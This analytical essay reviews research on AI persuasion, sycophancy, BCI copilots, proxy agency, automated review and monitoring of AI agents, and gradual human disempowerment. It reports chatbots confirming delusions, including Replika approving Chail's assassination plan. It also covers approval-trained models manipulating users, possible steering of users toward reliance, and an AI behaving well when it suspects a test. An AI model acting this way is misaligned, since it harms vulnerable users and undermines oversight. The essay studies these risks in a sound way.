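In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm outside the laboratory. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them worked. To protect privacy, an automated tool read and rated the conversations.

They call a person disempowered in a situation when her beliefs are false, or when her judgements or actions don't reflect her own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't express her view. Merely losing a skill doesn't count, so a driver who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS isn't disempowered.

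The tool could rarely detect whether any of this had happened, so it mostly rated the potential for it. Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three kinds, and occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Rates were higher when people discussed relationships or health. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 severe cases daily.

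Some of these cases look a lot like one thinking system made of two parts. People asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words with few or no changes, and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times in one conversation. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people later regretted messages it had drafted, and one wrote, "it wasn't me".

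Most of this isn't evidence of steering. Sharma and colleagues count asking an AI to write a love letter as potential disempowerment because the person hands over a decision, whether or not the AI steers them. Their category is broader than steering, so a low rate within it is mildly reassuring. But they could examine only single conversations, so their figures would miss a slow drift over months in which each conversation looked harmless.

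Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave more approval than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This is what Cheng and colleagues would predict, so training on approval could make the problem worse. The problem became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The models had changed, but the kind of people who leave ratings, or how much they trusted the AI, might have changed too.

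### How persuasive an AI can be

An AI with an aim is more dangerous if it is good at persuading people, and recent systems are very good at it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

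This makes it harder to dismiss the revised objection from goals as a worry about future machines. That objection concerns systems that pursue conflicting goals too effectively for the user to resist. But persuading someone to give to charity isn't necessarily manipulation, since a canvasser or an AI can do it with true information and good reasons.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures a model's efficacy, which is how much it changes what people believe or do, and its propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative methods. The two can differ because a model could persuade people with good arguments, or often use manipulative methods without convincing anyone. The experiments used conversations about public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

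Testing either quantity doesn't show what the model would do if nobody gave it a position to argue for. A model could be very persuasive when assigned a position and still not try to persuade people otherwise.

### An AI copilot for the brain

The systems described so far interact with people through words, but a brain-computer interface with an AI copilot, which is about the closest coupling anyone has built, takes part in the person's movements. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes and decoded how a person was trying to move a cursor or a robotic arm. Because scalp recordings are noisy, a copilot inferred the person's goal and helped complete the movement.

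With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at about 3.9 times the previous rate. The participant could also move blocks with the robotic arm, which had been impossible without the copilot. Only one participant was paralysed, so the gain might be quite different for other people. The improvement is still large, and it supports the defender of continuity because the machine used its intelligence to carry out what the person wanted.

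The copilot can do this only if it infers the right aim. Suppose a woman with a similar device usually reaches for the cup on her right, and the copilot gives that a 90% chance before she does anything. Today she wants the cup on her left. Her brain signal is noisy and points the right way only 70% of the time. When the copilot reads "left", the probability that she wants the left cup rises from 10% to

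(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 21%.

A copilot that follows the more probable aim will still steer her to the right. If the errors are independent, it needs three "left" readings in a row before it switches to the left. By then the arm may have picked up the wrong cup.

The copilot makes the best choice it can from the evidence, and over many days it will be right more often than if it relied on each signal alone. But it also makes her more likely to do what she has usually done, even though no one has behaved badly. The better it predicts her habits, the more effort she needs to depart from them. A copilot that assigns a 99% probability to the right-hand cup needs six readings before it chooses the other one.

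Experiments of this kind can detect a missed target because the researchers choose which target the participant is supposed to hit. At home, nobody else knows which cup she wanted. If the arm brings the right-hand cup and she drinks from it, the log will record a success, and she may even decide that it was the one she wanted.

A developer could also bias the copilot's starting probabilities towards a sponsor's drink, though Lee and colleagues did nothing like this. With such a bias, the woman would have to resist the arm to get a different drink.

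### Feeling in control

People often notice when a machine overrules them. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, cites research in which YouTube's autoplay and recommendations made people feel less in control. But it argues that a well-personalised AI can have the opposite effect. It uses "proxy agency" to mean that a person experiences an AI's actions as her own will because the AI so reliably does what she intends.

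The argument draws on psychological experiments about the feeling of being the author of one's actions. This feeling depends partly on how easily a person selects an action, and less than one might think on who carries it out. When an AI proposes exactly what a user was about to choose, the action is very easy to select, so the user may feel that they are acting when they have only agreed to the proposal.

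The paper's example is an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her trades. She approves every trade it makes because its choices look like hers and the returns meet her targets. Then, under pressure from competitors, the agent begins to exploit less-informed traders in thinly traded shares. She may be able to see every trade, but it doesn't occur to her to ask whether they are wrong, because they feel like her own competent strategy.

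The concern with proxy agency is that people will feel too close to the results of tasks they delegate, whereas the usual worry about delegation is that they will feel too distant from the results to care about them. The theory predicts that people with highly personalised agents will be slow to intervene when the agents start doing harm. Nobody has yet tested this prediction with such agents, and the paper contains no data of its own.

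But the slot machine players who stop the reels themselves show that people can feel in control when they aren't. The feeling depends largely on whether what happens matches what a person intends. The two match when an AI does what she intends, but also when her intentions shift to fit what the AI does. The second seems to have happened to the people who wrote with a biased assistant and said that it hadn't influenced their arguments. A person can't easily tell from her own experience which is happening.

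An experimenter could test whether an AI steers its user by secretly changing the AI's suggestions and seeing whether the user's choices change with them. The experimenter could then give the user a new reason to choose differently and see whether the AI adapts. If the choices follow the suggestions but the suggestions don't follow the user's reasons, the AI is in control, however free the user feels.

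Something similar may happen with knowledge. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari, 2026) describes spending hours asking AI systems about a subject and coming away with a vivid sense of having done research, but having written and remembered little. Adhikari develops a theory from this personal observation, which is not a research finding. Still, the observation suggests that directing an AI can feel like thinking even when the user has done little thinking.

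*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes that AI partners should show users what they are trying to do, adapt their help as users learn, and always let users contest or override them. These rules are sensible for both copilots and chatbots. But warnings about bias made no difference to the people writing with a biased assistant, so showing users what a system is doing may not be enough to protect them.

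### Delusions shared with a chatbot

In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing the plan with Sarai, his companion on the chatbot service Replika. When he told Sarai that he was a trained assassin, it replied with approval, and it also told him that the plan could work.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, argues that such a delusion can be spread across the user and the chatbot and develop through their conversation, so we shouldn't think of it as something the chatbot transmits to the user or that the user has alone. This applies the extended mind thesis to a case where the thinking goes badly wrong.

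Osler points out that a chatbot stores and returns what a person tells it, like Otto's notebook, but also talks like another person. People look to others to confirm what is real. A husband who remembers a holiday with his wife may correct her account as well as add to it, so his agreement gives her some reason to be more confident. A chatbot that agrees with everything also makes her more confident, but its agreement is not evidence that she is right.

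Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. A sensible friend would agree with him 80% of the time if they were spying and 20% of the time if they weren't. If the friend agrees, the man should raise his estimate to 50%. If a second, independent friend agrees, he should raise it to 80%. But if a chatbot would agree in either case, its agreement is not evidence, and his estimate should stay at 20%. If he asks the chatbot twice and treats its answers like those of two independent friends, he will end up at 80% with no new evidence.

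The chatbot didn't need a hostile aim to harm Chail. A system made to be good company can be expected to agree with its user, and nothing suggests that this one wanted the Queen dead or gained anything from his plan. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in a small number of conversations in which Claude emphatically confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. Some of those users then acted on their beliefs.

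Chail's case can't show how much difference the chatbot made. He had a clinical diagnosis of delusions and hallucinations, and he might have gone to Windsor anyway. Osler's account explains how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion, but only studies of many people could show how often this happens.

Not everyone who is close to a chatbot is deluded. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) criticize institutions for presuming that such people are, particularly those who are neurodivergent or relate to AI in unusual ways. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, many users said they had lost something that mattered to them. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that critics treated these accounts as symptoms instead of listening.

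Their complaint is fair, and it doesn't conflict with the experiments. Jakesch and colleagues compared groups and found that people with one assistant ended up with different opinions from people with another. They didn't assume that any particular writer was confused, and the groups can differ on average even if a given user understands her situation perfectly well.

### How to find steering by an AI for its own ends

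Researchers have shown that AI systems can change what people believe and intend, and that training a model on approval can teach it to manipulate simulated users. They haven't shown an AI system steering real people over a long period to serve its own goals.

The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, whose models often carried harmful behaviour from their training settings into different ones. A model might have learned to want approval and looked for it everywhere, or it might equally have learned a habit, such as agreeing with people, and kept it whether or not the habit was rewarded.

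Kenton and colleagues' test for goals suggests a way to separate these, since only a system with a goal would adapt when the consequences of its behaviour changed. If researchers suspected that an assistant had the goal of keeping its users, they could give it to volunteers for six months, without instructing it to keep them or rewarding it for doing so. A volunteer in one group could have the assistant afterwards only if she had come to rely on it more, and a volunteer in the other only if she had learned to manage without it. The assistant would come across its group's rule in a document it had to read for another purpose.

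If the AI system flattered people and encouraged reliance in both groups, that would look like a habit. If it encouraged reliance in one group and independence in the other, it would be adapting to whatever kept each group using it. The researchers would also have to give it unrelated tasks to see whether it pursued the same end there.

They would then need to show that it had changed the volunteers. They could record everyone's opinions and habits before the study, at its end, and three months after taking the assistant away. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one on opinions in Jakesch and colleagues' survey, they would need about 400 people in each group to finish. If half dropped out, they would have to recruit about 1,600 in total.

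Even this study's results could be misleading, because the assistant might take the rule in the document as a hint about what the researchers wanted, or suspect a test and behave unusually well. Its past training might also have rewarded it for keeping users, and only someone who knew how the developer had trained it could rule that out.

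## Whether the human part keeps a function as AI improves

An AI that had no hostile goal and never steered anyone could still leave its human partner with nothing to do. It would be enough for someone, perhaps the partner herself, to notice that the work goes better without her. Licklider expected the partnership he proposed between humans and computers to be an interim stage, and later evidence gives some idea of how such stages end.

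### The bottleneck argument

While an AI is worse than a person at most of a job, the AI limits what the two can do together, so improving it improves the pair. Later the person becomes the limit, and an AI working alone may outcompete the pair, as niplav expects. The person thinks more slowly than the AI and may be unable to contribute until the AI translates its increasingly alien concepts into human terms.

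Suppose a woman takes ten hours to write a report, then hands eight hours of that work to an AI. If the AI works four times as fast as she did, the report takes four hours. If the AI works instantly, the report takes two hours, all of them hers, so her employer can save more time only by cutting her part. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has encountered a textbook example, because its AI now writes code faster than people can review it.

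A better interface would help a person check an AI's work only until the AI's gains in speed cancelled out the benefit. Suppose she can check 20 pages a day, and the AI's output starts at 20 pages a day and doubles every year. An interface that doubled her checking speed would let her keep up for one year.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages the AI writes each day | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
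| Share she can check | 100% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share she can check at double speed | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

Doubling her speed postpones the decline by one year, the time the AI's output takes to double. An interface that makes her *k* times as fast postpones it by log₂ *k* years, so even a tenfold improvement would delay it by only about three years and four months. To keep up indefinitely, she would need an interface that kept doubling her speed every year, and at some point her brain, rather than the connection, would limit her.

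The table assumes that she has to check every page. She could instead check a sample, as a factory inspector does with bolts, as long as mistakes are common enough for a sample to include some. The AI could also help her check, and that help would improve as the AI did. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review the evidence on this kind of help and find it mixed. In one set of experiments, listening to two capable models argue raised the accuracy of weaker judges from 60% to 88%. Those judges lacked information that the debaters had, and in other settings the gain shrank or disappeared.

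### Human-computer chess

By 1998, computers could already do part of what made Garry Kasparov a better chess player than Veselin Topalov. That June, a year after Kasparov lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the two men played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. They drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. He later wrote in the New York Review of Books (2010) that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

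In 2005, the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of humans and machines. Kasparov reports that a strong player with an ordinary laptop was too good for Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess. But the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and beat teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in getting the computers to examine the right positions deeply. The human part still mattered a great deal, but no longer mainly for its skill at chess.

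In 2014, Kevin Kelly reported in Wired that human-computer teams had won 53 games in that year's freestyle chess championship, while computers on their own had won 42. This suggests that teams still had an edge, but the evidence is weak because the totals don't show how many of each kind took part. In 2024, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that chess programs had for years been so strong that adding a person didn't help and might even do harm. He explained that the person had mostly chosen between programs when they disagreed, and that a program could now do that too.

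These reports suggest that human input stopped helping some time after 2014, but they don't show which year. Correspondence chess, where players may use computers, doesn't show it either, because nearly all the games in its top events now end in draws and a small human contribution would rarely show in the results.

### Experiments with the better partner as the benchmark

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern in other kinds of work. They pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They express the differences in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*, so *g* = 0.5 means the average shifted by half the typical spread of results.

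The pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever partner was better alone.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |

The figure for creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is probably not due to chance.

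One research team in the collection ran the same experiment with different materials. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. For the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and person-AI pairs 90%. For the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pairs 69%, which is worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. People judging the reviews were barely better than chance, so when they disagreed with the AI, they usually had no good reason to.

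In more than 95% of the systems studied, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The results mostly concern this one way of combining humans and AI, which may not be the best. Only three of the experiments assigned humans and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, the combination did slightly better than either the human or the AI alone, but there were too few results to be confident of this.

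Margondai and colleagues stress that the AI systems were also mostly simpler and older than today's language models, but some newer cases they add look similar. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, but doctors who used it did little better than doctors without it, with median scores of 76% and 74%. People can also rely on AI too much. When radiologists saw incorrect suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%.

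Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is more negative than the one from 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. It also depends on the 171 results from experiments that tested the AI alone. Most researchers in this field still don't run that test, so although their studies can show that AI helps people, they can't show whether people improve the AI's results.

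Pairs did better in the new analysis when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes humans will keep a role, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

Their own project is an example of the trend. AI agents searched for the studies, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The three researchers set the rules beforehand and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The same three did their 2024 review of 74 papers without such a system.

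### Who checks the work

Experiments usually last about an hour and use tasks with right answers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that somebody normally reviews before they go in.

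Output per active programmer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The researchers estimate that AI itself accounts for a smaller increase, to about 1.46 times the earlier level. They are cautious about the exact size because the programmers chose when to start using AI. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. People commented on about 39% of pull requests at first and about 21% later. Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting.

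The reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of the total, because pull requests arrived faster than they could read them. Nobody had decided to remove the reviewers. The code didn't get obviously worse, since programmers had to undo changes no more often than before, although that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear. If the quality did hold up, the company has less reason to bring the reviewers back.

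A silent approval could mean that the reviewer read the code and found nothing wrong, or that she didn't read it. Margondai and colleagues suggest testing this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve 19 out of 20 planted errors, they have almost stopped affecting what the company ships, even though its records show a human approval on every change.

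Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic estimates its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from start to finish, given a general instruction, while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work is at this level or the one below, where Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude isn't yet fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

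Anthropic calculated these figures itself. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The rise since February is so large that it is probably real, but the 26% figure could be far from the true value.

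Humans do little of the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic, by the company's own figures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on its main internal platform. Automated monitors check every action and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a human. A machine chooses which ones, though they may well be the ones that matter most.

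OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more evidence that the human part still has a function. It reports that over half of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the previous six months, involved at least one human intervention. People at the company also still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

This measurement is also OpenAI's own, and another AI judged which tasks had succeeded. The figure doesn't show that the interventions were necessary, since a researcher may correct an agent that would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI could test this by forbidding intervention on a random half of the tasks and comparing the results. Until someone does, the figure is evidence that people are involved in the longer tasks, and somewhat weaker evidence that the tasks need them.

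### Cyborg periods and gradual disempowerment

In *Cyborg Periods* (2023), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar call the middle stage a "cyborg period", a stretch of time when a human working with an AI does better than either alone. Humans alone do best before this period, and AI alone does best after it. Different kinds of work go through these stages at different times. In the experiments above, identifying birds was in its cyborg period, while spotting fake reviews was not. Chess had a cyborg period of roughly 15 to 20 years.

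People often support the continuity argument with their own experience. A programmer who gets twice as much done with an AI may conclude that it has extended her mind. She may be right, but anyone in a cyborg period would have the same experience, so she can't infer from it how long the period will last.

Working with AI might also shorten the time the human part keeps a function, by making people worse at the job. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of 19 doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect this share, so the drop could have another explanation. Calculators seem to have improved schoolchildren's skills, though critics expected them to make people worse at arithmetic.

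Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these systems needed people to run. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence even when nobody in charge cares about them. If AI can do the work, that influence weakens, and people may also find it harder to use what remains. For example, they may ask the government to regulate companies that no longer need their labour, but the government may no longer need their taxes. This can happen without any AI seeking power, as long as each employer or minister chooses AI when it is the cheaper or better option.

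The way rich countries treat pensioners may be the strongest evidence that people can keep their influence after the economy no longer depends on their work. Most pensioners don't work, yet governments pay them a great deal and are afraid to offend them. But pensioners acquired their rights when the state needed them, and they live among workers who expect to retire one day. It is less clear that people would keep their rights if hardly anyone was needed.

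The Danish labour market showed little sign of the process. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of 25,000 workers there, which found that two years of AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. Agents that can finish a task by themselves may have different effects from chatbots.

### What people might still contribute

People might keep the right to decide even when they add no skill. A patient can refuse an operation though her surgeon knows far more than she does, and nobody thinks she must be good at medicine to have that right. Giving people the final say about hotel reviews led to four more mistakes in every hundred. An increase like that might be well worth accepting to let people make decisions about their own lives.

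The bottleneck argument also depends on competition, and much of life doesn't involve competing with AI. A woman who takes a month to decide whether to move abroad won't lose her place to an AI that could have decided in a second. Ordinary chess tournaments ban computers, and many people still play and watch the game. It is harder for a company to ban AI if its rivals don't, and harder still for an army.

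A human's right to decide also has to affect outcomes. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 41 government policies that require humans to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. Such a policy can make things worse by reassuring everyone that somebody is in control.

The next reply is that a person can still have something useful to do even if an AI is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or plan 20 gardens in an hour, and a man can write one report or plan one garden. For each garden planned, the AI gives up five reports and the man gives up only one, so the two of them produce more if he plans gardens and the AI writes reports.

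Comparative advantage doesn't mean that he can live on what he earns. If running another copy of the AI costs £2 an hour, that copy can plan gardens for 10p each, and nobody will pay him more than 10p an hour to do the same. Comparative advantage protects his wages only while AI is scarce. It also doesn't give him any say over which gardens people want.

That leaves values, which may be an input only humans can supply. Margondai and colleagues distinguish between knowing what you want and being able to tell whether you have got it, both of which people call judgement. The second is a skill, so an AI may surpass people at it and a person may lose it. The first isn't obviously a skill, because a person can't be worse than an AI at having her own preferences, although the AI might be better at predicting them.

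This seems the best of the three replies, but she could supply her values without deciding anything. Patients supply the blood that their test results depend on, but they don't take part in the diagnosis. An AI could similarly learn what she values and then act on a stored record of it. If she was away for a week, the AI would carry on as before. Her influence would be real, but it would come from the values she held when the AI last checked, and it would fade as her values changed and the record didn't.

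Human direction might also come from very few people. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. The human part keeps its function in that company, but 9,900 or more people are no longer needed for the work.

Even an aligned AI may leave a person with nothing to do. If a woman wants accurate accounts and her AI does them better alone, it serves her by leaving her out. The same may be true of her letters, her investments and eventually most of her job. If she also wants to do some things herself, an AI aligned with what she would endorse will leave those things to her, even if it could do them better. So her own AI's alignment can protect her role in her own life, if she cares about having one and the AI knows it.

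An AI aligned with a programmer can't protect her role in other people's projects. Her employer's AI may be perfectly aligned with her employer, who wants the code written quickly and doesn't particularly care whether she writes it. If every employer has an AI like that, each may get what it asked for while she and most of her colleagues lose the influence they had because they were needed.
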